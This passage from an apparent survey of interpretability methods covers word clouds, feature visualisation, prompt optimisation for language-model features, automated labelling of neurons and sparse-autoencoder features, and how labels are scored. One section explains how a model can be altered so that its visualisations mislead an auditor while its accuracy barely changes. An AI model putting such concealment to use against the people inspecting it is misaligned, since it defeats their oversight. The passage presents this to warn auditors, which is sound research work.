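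The resulting atlas resembles a word cloud of a whole layer, with pictures instead of words and with meaningful positions. But the photos determine what can appear in it, and a badly chosen grid can hide a feature in an average.

The researchers used the atlas to make predictions they could test. One picture associated with great white sharks looked like the stitching on a baseball, apparently because the same detector responded to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photo of a grey whale made the model classify it as a great white shark. Ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 photos, produced the intended class about two times in five.

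*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) summarizes one class of photos at a time. For each photo, it records the most active channels in each layer of InceptionV1 (a channel is a filter applied at every position). It counts how often each channel appears for the class and draws the image generated to excite that channel at a size that depends on the count. Lines connect channels that strongly influence each other. The graph for the tench, a kind of fish, includes a channel for hands holding fish, presumably because many photos show anglers with their catch. The counts show that this channel is often active on tench photos, but measuring how much the prediction depends on the hands would require removing them.

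### Why the method struggles with text

A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there are no words between "green" and "red". One could change the word vectors gradually instead, but the result may not be close to the vector of any real token.

A workaround is to let each position hold a mixture of tokens. If token $v$ has score $z_v$, its share of the mixture is

$$\frac{e^{z_v / t}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'} / t}}.$$

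The temperature $t$ starts high and falls during the search. If two tokens score 2 and 1, their shares are 73 and 27 per cent at $t = 1$, but at $t = 0.1$ the first token's share is over 99.99 per cent. The search can therefore begin with smooth changes and end with nearly pure tokens.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used a version of this method to generate short phrases that activated neurons more strongly than phrases found by a simple corpus search. The method was much less reliable for BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, and often couldn't get back to the starting activation. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence became gibberish.

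Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons. In one sentence, "hands" was the best word for the position they were changing, but its share of the mixture became so small that the search couldn't return to it. The search ended with a choice among three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly while the tokens with the most similar vectors didn't, so the search had no gradual path to follow.

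### Fluent dreaming, step by step

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, avoid mixtures and replace one real token at a time. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for prompts that activate a feature but still resemble ordinary text. For a prompt $\mathbf{t}$ of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = f(\mathbf{t}) - \lambda\, C(\mathbf{t}), \qquad C(\mathbf{t}) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

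$C$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when a language model finds the tokens hard to predict, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency matters. Because the best value of $\lambda$ differs from feature to feature, EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each position in each prompt, use the gradient to list the 512 tokens that look most likely to improve the score.
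3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with one from the list.
4. Run the model on all 256 new prompts and keep the best one for each value of $\lambda$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts except one, to help the search escape from dead ends.

The gradient only proposes replacements here. Swapping a word is a large change, so the algorithm measures the real score before it accepts anything.

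Two of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for one neuron illustrate the compromise. The first is fairly ordinary text ending in "so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The second is mostly garbled, with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The garbled prompt scores higher at $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.34 versus 6.99), but the ordinary one scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (3.86 versus 2.00).

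EPO returns a Pareto frontier of the prompts it has found. A prompt is on the frontier if no other prompt is at least as good on both activation and fluency and better on one. The reader can choose how much fluency to give up for higher activation. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as reasonably ordinary text.

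### The "example" neuron

Those two prompts belong to neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on this neuron 60 times from different random prompts. The table shows the relevant part of some results.

| Part of the prompt | Kind of trigger | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | Ordinary phrase | 3.48 | 7.34 |
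| "(i.e" | Ordinary phrase | 4.95 | 5.37 |
| "ejemplo" | Spanish for "example" | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| "Exsample" | Misspelling | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "For exampl," | Misspelling | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "ie example, if" | Combination | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "for EX'd example" | Combination | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "example f.ie." | Combination | 8.02 | 7.43 |

The neuron also responded to "exmaple", a misspelling that might turn up only in a very large corpus. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary texts could have revealed many of these triggers, but they argue that the combinations would be almost impossible to find in training data. They think these prompts suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the evidence.

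The listed activations don't establish this addition, because the rest of each prompt differs. Another prompt ending in "so for example" has an activation of 10.13, 2.79 higher than the one in the table, so the surrounding text can matter more than a second phrase. A better test would keep the rest of the prompt fixed and remove one phrase at a time. Because "ejemplo" appeared in a garbled prompt, testing it in ordinary Spanish sentences would show whether the neuron responds to the word in normal use.

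The picture is also incomplete for weaker activations. Almost all activations above 5 came from phrases about examples, but many other prompts produced activations up to 5.

This neuron is unusually easy to understand. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six other neurons, the more fluent results included "I think Jace is the surprise m", which is little help in interpreting a neuron. The highest activation also varied between runs, from 2.4 to 10.2 for the "example" neuron, so one unsuccessful run is weak evidence that a feature has no strong trigger.

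EPO does not always beat a corpus search. Its prompts activated the "example" neuron more strongly than the best texts in 500 million tokens of the Pile, even at an ordinary level of fluency. But in a test with random directions inside the model, a search of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO when the generated prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6.

### Larger changes and SAE features

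Changing one token at a time can leave the search stuck. If a useful word consists of two tokens, adding only the first may make the prompt worse, so EPO never adds the second. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) adds larger changes to EPO in two ways. In one version, a language model periodically rewrites EPO's candidates in more natural English, and EPO continues from the rewrites. In the other, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text replaces most of the tokens but keeps those that contribute most to the activation.

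Graham and colleagues report that both versions balance activation and fluency better than the original EPO. Their benchmark includes 205 SAE features, chosen to range from features for a single word to features that respond to whole paragraphs in a certain language. They count only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values often come from repeating a word. On a subset of examples, cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings of fluency. They still consider current methods not fluent enough for practical safety work.

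A search can also satisfy its objective in an unintended way. In another task, Graham and colleagues used EPO to change a sentence in a story so that economists would be more likely to find a politician's healthcare plan "rash" than "sound". EPO produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. For an SAE feature, a similar shortcut might usefully reveal that the feature responds to a word and not to the concept a reader had in mind.

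### Can a generated input be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that somebody with access to an image model can make its visualisations show almost anything. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. They add a classifier $E$ that gives 1 for a real photo and 0 for a generated image, and combine the three with a large constant $k$:

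$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)).$$

On a real photo, the first term is zero and $A$ responds to feathers. During visualisation, the second term is zero and the generated image shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues made this change to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With another method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a different network nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy. An outside auditor therefore shouldn't rely on visualisations of a model that its developer may have altered.

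Most researchers study models that nobody has tampered with, so an experiment on an unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant to them. Geirhos and colleagues generated images for the network's classes and compared the activations they caused with those caused by real photos. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a generated image were no more similar to those for real photos of the same class than the activations for photos of different classes were to each other. The similarity rose only in later layers. At least for this network and visualisation method, the generated images therefore led to the same output as real photos largely through different processing.

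Text may have the same problem. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) finds that optimised prompts consist of tokens that are rare in the corpus, and that simple classifiers can distinguish them from natural prompts using the model's activations. A fooling circuit for text would need such a classifier.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which inputs activate a feature least and most doesn't guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than guessing the midpoint of its range, even if the feature belongs to a trained neural network. If the activation ranges from 0 to 10, guessing 5 for every input is never wrong by more than 5, and knowing the two extreme inputs doesn't guarantee a smaller error. For example, the same prompt could most strongly activate both a neuron that responds to all phrases about examples and a neuron that responds only to that prompt.

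This doesn't mean that visualisations usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using them with real examples for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis. The baseball patches fit that advice, because the idea that came from the picture was then tested on real photos. The mathematical argument also applies to a list of only the strongest corpus texts, which is another reason to include weaker ones.

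### Comparing generated prompts with a corpus summary

Generated prompts show what could excite a feature, while a corpus summary shows what usually does in a particular kind of text. When they disagree, a small experiment can often explain why. In the refund example, suppose the corpus cloud contains "not", "refund" and "disappointed", but the generated prompts contain only "not" and "refund". "Disappointed" may just be common in emails about refunds, or it may excite the feature and the search missed it. Adding and removing the word in a few real emails would help show which is true.

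Suppose the generated prompts also contain "chargeback", which never occurs in the corpus. If natural sentences about chargebacks activate the feature, the corpus was too narrow. If only the garbled generated prompts activate it, the word may be an artefact of the search, though the prompts could still be useful for studying how the model reacts to strange inputs.

Pooling the generated prompts into a word cloud can mislead readers who take a word's size as a measure of how often people use it. A word may recur in 50 of 60 runs because the search finds it easily, even if people rarely write it. A plain list of prompts, each with its activation and cross-entropy, avoids this misreading.

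Running time limits the comparison to a small number of features. One EPO run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor, so running it once for each feature in a dictionary of 16,000 would take about 37 days. A corpus scan can collect examples for all of them at the same time.

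## Describing features in sentences when there are millions

The classifiers of Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had 30 features each, so one person could study every cloud in an afternoon. An SAE for a large model can have millions of features. At ten seconds per cloud, looking at a million clouds would take 116 days without a break. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of AI models, lets people search more than 50 million features and other directions. Looking at a cloud for each of them would take about 16 years at the same speed.

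In a large dictionary of features, word clouds are also harder to search than sentences. Somebody searching the clouds for "refund" would miss a feature whose cloud's largest words were "chargeback" and "reimburse". Software can match a query to a written description by meaning, so the same search could find a feature described as "customers asking for their money back". Neuronpedia offers this kind of search.

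### What a feature page adds

Feature 15300 in layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has the label "Trucks and related vehicles" on Neuronpedia. The site's feature pages have several other elements, each of which corrects a different distortion that a word cloud introduces.

| Element | What a cloud gets wrong or leaves out | What the element still doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
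| Activation histogram | How often the feature is active, and whether its strongest activations are typical | Which texts caused the weak activations |
| Highlighted examples | The context and order of the words | Patterns that occur only at lower strengths |
| Tokens promoted and suppressed | The feature's effect on the output | Effects that pass through later layers |
| Written label | The theme, which readers have to guess from separate words | The evidence for the theme |
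| Box for testing new text | Words that don't occur in the corpus | Anything the reader doesn't think of trying |

A word cloud for the truck feature might contain "pickup". The highlighted examples would show whether the feature is active on "pickup" only in sentences about vehicles or also in "a pickup in sales".

The label describes only what activates this feature. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) amplified the feature and found that it promotes "load", "loading", "freight" and "sleeper". None of this is in the label, because the model that wrote it was given only activating examples. For other labels on the site, the model was also given the promoted tokens, so two labels that look alike may rest on different evidence.

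### How a language model writes a label

For *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method in detail. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, showed GPT-4 the 20 texts with the highest activations. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

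The results were mostly bad. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that most of the neurons they described weren't very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the highest-confidence explanations, and little to no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described.

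Part of the problem was using neurons as the unit. When Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easy to explain, the average score in layer 10 was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the search optimised them for this score, but it suggested that better units would be easier to label.

Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features and released the code. Their pipeline works as follows:

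1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Select 40 activating passages of 32 tokens for each feature.
3. Put double angle brackets around the active tokens and list their strengths after each passage.
4. Ask a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for a short description of the common pattern.

The prompt includes a worked example with three passages. In the first, the marked words are "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9. The others contain "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". All three passages clearly contain idioms, but they aren't enough to establish the positive sentiment, since the feature might respond just as strongly to "kicked the bucket". The label doesn't indicate that the sentiment is less certain than the idioms.

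Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't significantly improve the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels were not much better than Llama's, and both were similar in quality to labels a person wrote.

The choice of passages made a larger difference. Shown the strongest examples of one feature, the model described a buffer, something that separates or protects. Shown examples from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", so the feature seems to respond partly to spelling. The wider label identified activating passages with 93 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent for the narrow one. For another feature, the wider sample led to a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions and articles, with 54 per cent accuracy, while the strongest examples led to a clear description of food and leftovers, with 89 per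 cent.

Recent projects still use the same basic steps. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shows the labelling model some documents in which the feature is inactive, marks only tokens where the feature exceeds 10 per cent of its maximum, and limits the description to 20 words. A pattern that appears in both the active and inactive documents can't be what activates the feature, so the inactive documents help rule out wrong descriptions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two models from different developers write labels and test each other's, so a label has to work for a model that didn't write it.

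### Describing what a feature does to the output

One feature in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes words related to war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two.

One of the paper's methods, TokenChange, measures the effect directly. It runs 32 random prompts of 32 tokens through the model twice, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high value. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the average change is

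$$\Delta_v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left( \ell_v^{\text{amplified}}(t) - \ell_v(t) \right),$$

where $\ell_v(t)$ is the model's raw score for $v$ as the next token at position $t$, and $N$ is the number of positions. If the score for "war" rises from 1 to 4 at one position and from 2 to 3 at another, the average change is 2. A language model then writes a description from the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking. The paper's other method takes the promoted tokens from the weights, which requires less computation but works less well in early layers.

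In the paper, combining all three sources of input and output evidence consistently worked better than single methods, but asking a model to merge the separate descriptions into one summary made the results worse. A feature page should therefore give two sentences, one for what activates the feature and one for what it promotes.

The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had both passed a test. For 41 per cent of the features, the descriptions were similar. For 23 per cent, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for another 23 per cent the two complemented each other, as in the war example. For the remaining 13 per cent, the descriptions had no clear relation.

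The researchers used prompts based on the output evidence to activate 62 per cent of the sampled "dead" features in the shared stream between layers and 9 per cent of those in the MLP layers. In 73 per cent of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. Sentences that a language model wrote from the descriptions worked in only 12 per cent. The researchers tried almost ten times as many token sequences as sentences, which probably explains some of the difference. But turning a token list into a sentence may also have removed the token needed to activate the feature.

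### Agents that revise their descriptions

The newest methods let a language model run its own experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes, refines and ranks explanations. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output*, writes a description of the activating inputs, another of the promoted outputs, and a third that connects them. It tests the first on new texts that should activate the feature and on similar ones that shouldn't. It tests the second by amplifying the feature in contexts that activate it and observing which tokens become more likely. If a description fails, the agent rewrites it or collects more evidence, for up to ten rounds.

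Among 215 features with good descriptions of both sides, the two sides expressed the same concept in only 29.3 per cent. In 63.7 per cent they were different but related, as in these examples:

| Label on Neuronpedia | What activates the feature | Examples of promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Currency and exchange rates | Currency terms | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" |
| Isolation and individualism | The word "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" |
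| "Get it right" | The phrase "get it right" | "first", "primera", "attempt" |

Somebody who amplified the second feature to make a model write about individualism would probably be surprised by the result.

The third description needs more caution, because a language model can find a link between almost any two topics. DAFI doesn't always report one, and it established no connection for a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Two researchers who rated 40 features also mostly agreed with the automatic scores for these links. A stricter check would pair each input description with the output description of a different feature and count how often the judge still finds a convincing link.

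DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, compared with 4,840 for TokenChange. Running it on a dictionary of 16,000 features would take about 12 billion tokens, so the agent makes more sense for a few features that a researcher already cares about.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train the later layers of a language model to describe features' decoder directions in words. To label a feature, they insert its decoder direction into this model, without collecting any evidence for that individual feature. The model can describe features it wasn't trained on, including features from separately trained SAEs. This could make labelling much faster, but the descriptions come without any passages that a reader could check.

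### What the reader no longer sees

A sentence can state a condition that a word cloud can't show. One label from Paulo and colleagues' pipeline is "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue". A cloud for the same feature might contain just "he", "she" and "I", so readers would think the feature responds to pronouns in general. In the Yelp example from the first section, a label could specify that "go wrong" usually follows a negation.

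The disadvantage is that readers can't tell from the sentence whether it fits 39 of the 40 passages or 22, whereas they can see when a word cloud is incoherent. Another label from the pipeline, for example, begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". It fits nearly every noun and scored 0.56 in a test where guessing gives 0.5.

The labelling model and its instructions also affect the result. Paulo and colleagues instruct the model to write a concise description, allow it to ignore uninformative examples, and forbid lists of possible interpretations. For the earlier feature that responds to recipes, election results and refused refunds, the correct description is a list. A model that follows the instructions has to choose one pattern or write a description vague enough to cover all three, such as "practical information for the public".

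Atkinson and Feucht point out that even labels with good scores are often vague. They quote *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which suggests writing explanations in something more exact, such as a programming language. A rule like "active on 'refund' if 'not' occurs in the five preceding tokens" is easy to check automatically, but it would be hard to write one for a feature that responds to sarcasm.

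### Word clouds made from labels

When there are thousands of labels, researchers need to summarize the labels too. Bills and colleagues grouped similar neuron explanations and had GPT-4 name each group, according to a passage that Willison (2023) quotes. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 labelled features and also had a language model name the groups. Many of the features concern programming, and the team thinks this reflects the training data.

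*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* turns labels into word clouds for four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text. The printed words are many steps away from the model's activations:

1. An SAE with 114,688 features rewrites the activations of each layer.
2. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, writes a one-sentence caption for each image. These captions are the only texts.
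3. For each feature, the researchers keep the ten best captions and the ten best images. They rank captions by activation, and images by activation multiplied by how well the active area matches a coherent region.
4. They hide everything except the active words or image patches and their immediate neighbours.
5. One language model describes what is left of each image, and another does the same for the captions.
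6. The second model summarizes each set of ten descriptions as a short noun phrase, ignoring up to two that don't fit. If it finds no common pattern, it reports that instead.
7. Software reduces the words in these phrases to their dictionary forms, so that "dogs" becomes "dog".
8. A clustering program groups related words and picks topic words for the cloud.

The study concludes that concepts become more abstract in later layers. For images, the clouds include "fluffy" and "vehicle" at layer 5, "beak" and "ornate" at layer 15, and "foot", "head" and "mesh" at layer 20. For text, they include "assistant" and "helpful" at layer 5, "product" and "athlete" at layer 15, and "betrayal" and "biblical" at layer 20.

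The text words partly fit the conclusion, but "helpful" is already abstract at layer 5. The image words hardly fit it, because a foot is no more abstract than a vehicle.

Some of the words may not come from the features. The study's instructions to the describing model use "mesh" as an example of a visual pattern, and the instructions for step 6 use it again as a sample answer. "Helpful" and "assistant" are unlikely words for image captions, and could come from the default instruction for Qwen models, "You are a helpful assistant", if the researchers left it in the input.

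The instructions for step 6 also encourage confident summaries. In one sample set of ten descriptions, two are of a close-up of an eye, two are of a startled face, and two are of a giraffe's leg and some straw. The other four state only that no description was possible. The sample answer is still "human eye with expressive features". Describing each image before summarizing them raised the share of layer 5 features with a label from 66.4 to 98.8 per cent, but a model that learns from such examples may be finding patterns too easily.

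Image and text summaries overlap less often at layer 20 than at layer 5, although the study claims that images and text converge on shared concepts in later layers. Among features with both kinds of summary, the share whose summaries overlap at least partly in meaning falls from 33.7 per cent at layer 5 to 31.9 per cent at layer 20. As a share of all labelled features, it falls from 24 to 18 per cent. One feature has the image summary "pug dog" and the text summary "umpire". In the clouds, the two phrases would contribute to different pictures, and no reader could tell that they belong to the same feature.

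To support the claim about abstraction, the researchers would need to measure it without picking words from a cloud. People could rate how concrete a few hundred random summaries from each layer are, without knowing which layer each summary came from. Shuffling the layer numbers among the summaries many times would show how large a difference between layers can arise by chance.

The most important control is to run steps 4 to 8 on the same images and captions with randomly chosen patches and words left visible. Any word that is still prominent, perhaps including "mesh", probably comes from the data or the describing models. A second control would replace the SAE features with random directions in each layer, since "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" showed that random directions can have readable patterns too. If the summaries for random directions become equally abstract, the trend isn't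 specific to the SAE's features. Clustering the words of all four layers together would also help, so that the program picks topic words in the same way for each layer.

### Cloud, page or sentence?

A quick way to choose between a word cloud and an example page for a single feature is to put each of its ten highest-scoring words into a neutral context, such as "The refund" for "refund", and record the feature's activation. DAFI does something similar with the whole vocabulary when it has no example texts. If most of the words activate the feature on their own, context matters little and a cloud or short list is enough. If they don't, as with a feature that needs both "not" and "refund", readers should get the example page.

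Sentence descriptions are the right choice for searching a dictionary of features that is too large to browse. Each should preferably come with a score and a link to the passages it is based on. Once a search has produced a shortlist, readers should rely on the examples rather than the labels. Anyone who plans to amplify a feature or switch it off also needs a description of its effect on the model's output.

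## Testing whether a summary is right

A good summary of a feature lets somebody predict which new texts will activate it. To test a word cloud or label, researchers show it to a person or a language model along with some new texts, but without the examples used to make it. They ask which of the new texts activate the feature and compare the answers with the real activations.

Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of texts fitting the summary that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the summary:

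$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit and activate}}{\text{texts that fit}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit and activate}}{\text{texts that activate}}.$$

### A feature for "stop"

EleutherAI illustrates the difference with a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A cloud of the tokens it is active on would contain only the word "stop".

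Suppose a corpus of one million sentences has 2,000 with the word "stop". The word follows "don't" in 200 of them and "won't" in another 100, so the feature is active in 300 sentences. The table compares three summaries. F1 is a common way to combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Summary | Sentences that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
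| "stop" | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 100% | 0.26 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 200 | 200 | 100% | 67% | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 300 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The one-word cloud has full recall because every active sentence contains "stop". But a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect the feature to be active in 1,700 of the 2,000 sentences with that word. A cloud made from attribution scores might add "don't" and "won't", and the reader could then expect the feature to be active in "I don't know". As with the planted two-token rule, the cloud doesn't show that the words have to occur together.

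A random sample of sentences containing "stop" gives the precision, and a separate random sample of sentences that activate the feature gives the recall.

The tester also has to decide what fits, which is harder for a label than for a single word. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that more than 30 per cent of GPT-4's explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". One of them is "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether a sentence about pasta fits, so the explanation's precision can be high or low depending on who reads it.

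### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring is the method that Bills and colleagues used for those neurons. The score is the correlation, over all tokens $t$, between the activations $s_t$ that a language model predicts from the description and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}},$$

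where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages. Suppose the description is just "stop", so the model predicts 10 for that word and 0 for all others. In "please don't stop now", the real activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0. The correlation is a perfect 1, because it ignores the difference in scale. If the test also includes "the bus stop", where the feature is inactive, the correlation over all seven words drops to 0.65.

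Detection scoring is a simpler test in which the model predicts whether each whole passage activates the feature. Fuzzing is a similar test for single tokens. Some passages have the active tokens marked, others have the wrong tokens marked, and the model has to identify which markings are correct. A description that gives the right tokens but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

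Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 70B would cost an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the model's provider reveals the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, and $18,700 if it doesn't. The cheaper tests match human ratings about as well as simulation does. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

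Generation scoring, which PRISM uses, tests whether texts written from the description activate the feature. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of its descriptions produced no activating sentences, possibly because they left out necessary context. But generation scoring can fail to detect a description that is too narrow. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", but the description mentions only "don't". Sentences written from that description would all activate the feature, so the test would not show that "won't" is missing.

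### Why top-activating passages flatter a summary

Many tests use a feature's strongest passages and a few random ones. Both choices make a summary look better than it is.

Testing a summary only on the strongest activations doesn't show what it misses at lower strengths. For the earlier feature that responds to contracts and letters, the label "employment contracts" would have a recall of 100 per cent on the 40 strongest activations, but only about 1 per cent on all activations.

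Random passages make it too easy to get the inactive cases right. In the "stop" corpus, only 0.17 per cent of the inactive sentences contain the word. A test that uses 100 random inactive sentences has an 84 per cent chance of including none with "stop". In that case, the one-word summary would get every answer right, although its precision in the corpus is 15 per cent.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes a similar argument about OpenAI's simulation scores, which used five top-activating and five random excerpts for each neuron. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5 per cent.

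Near-miss texts, which resemble the activating ones but lack something required to activate the feature, are a much better test of precision. For "stop", they include "the bus stop" and "please stop". EleutherAI tried to find them automatically by taking texts that activate features with similar decoder directions. But two similar features may be active on the same text, so some supposed near misses also activate the feature being tested.

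### What happened to the best neuron explanations

To measure precision and recall directly, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each explanation, and the researchers put them into sentences to see whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these fitted the explanation.

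Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The simulation scores did not help identify the worse explanations, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1. But a strong correlation was unlikely because all 300 explanations had scores between 0.8 and 1.

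Explanations had an F1 of 0.56 when paired with their own neurons and 0.00 when paired with random ones, so they did contain information about their neurons. The margin shrank when the researchers let a linear classifier combine several neurons to predict whether a text fitted an explanation. F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose explanations had similar meanings, which would have looked like a success for the explanations if 16 random neurons had not reached 0.69.

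### Different scores for different faults

*FADE* separates some of the ways a description can be wrong. Its first score, clarity, is a form of generation scoring. The score is $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the probability that a text written from the description activates the feature more strongly than a random natural text does. It is 0 if the activations don't differ and 0.8 if $P$ is 0.9.

Responsiveness uses the same formula, but with natural texts that a language model has sorted by whether they contain the concept. Purity checks whether other texts also activate the feature strongly. The texts are ranked by activation, and purity is the average precision,

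$$\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j,$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall if only the top $j$ texts count as active. If the first and third of three texts contain the concept, purity is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2/3 = 0.83$.

One feature in *FADE* responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Sentences written from this description often fail to activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high, presumably because few of the natural texts mention belts in any other sense. The description has the same fault as "stop", and only clarity, the score based on newly written texts, reveals it.

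The paper also looked at neuron descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been optimised for simulation scores. The 10 per cent with the highest scores were only marginally better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and were worse in purity.

A comparison of four kinds of description for the same SAE includes one based on tf-idf, which is probably the closest to a word cloud:

| Source of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
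|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages, improved prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Labels on Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Tf-idf | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The tf-idf descriptions had higher responsiveness than Neuronpedia's labels and almost the same clarity, so simple word statistics can compete with sentences. But the tf-idf descriptions had the lowest purity of the four, meaning that texts without the described concept more often activated the feature strongly. The researchers had used *FADE* to improve the prompt for the best method, so its lead comes partly from tuning to the test.

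### Testing from weak to strong

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) compared three kinds of feature from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while building a system that predicts the outcomes of clinical trials. They were the 65,536 features of an SAE, the layer's 4,096 neurons, and an untrained dictionary of 65,536 random directions.

For each kind, a simple classifier selected the features that helped most to predict whether a trial would be completed or how many participants it would enrol. A language model then proposed two names for each selected feature, based on passages that did and didn't activate it. Shen used a second set of trial protocols to choose the better name and a third to test it. In the test, a language model was given only the name and had to sort ten passages that activated the feature from ten that didn't.

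The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and around 0 for guesses. With $TP$ and $TN$ as the correct "active" and "inactive" answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ as the wrong ones,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

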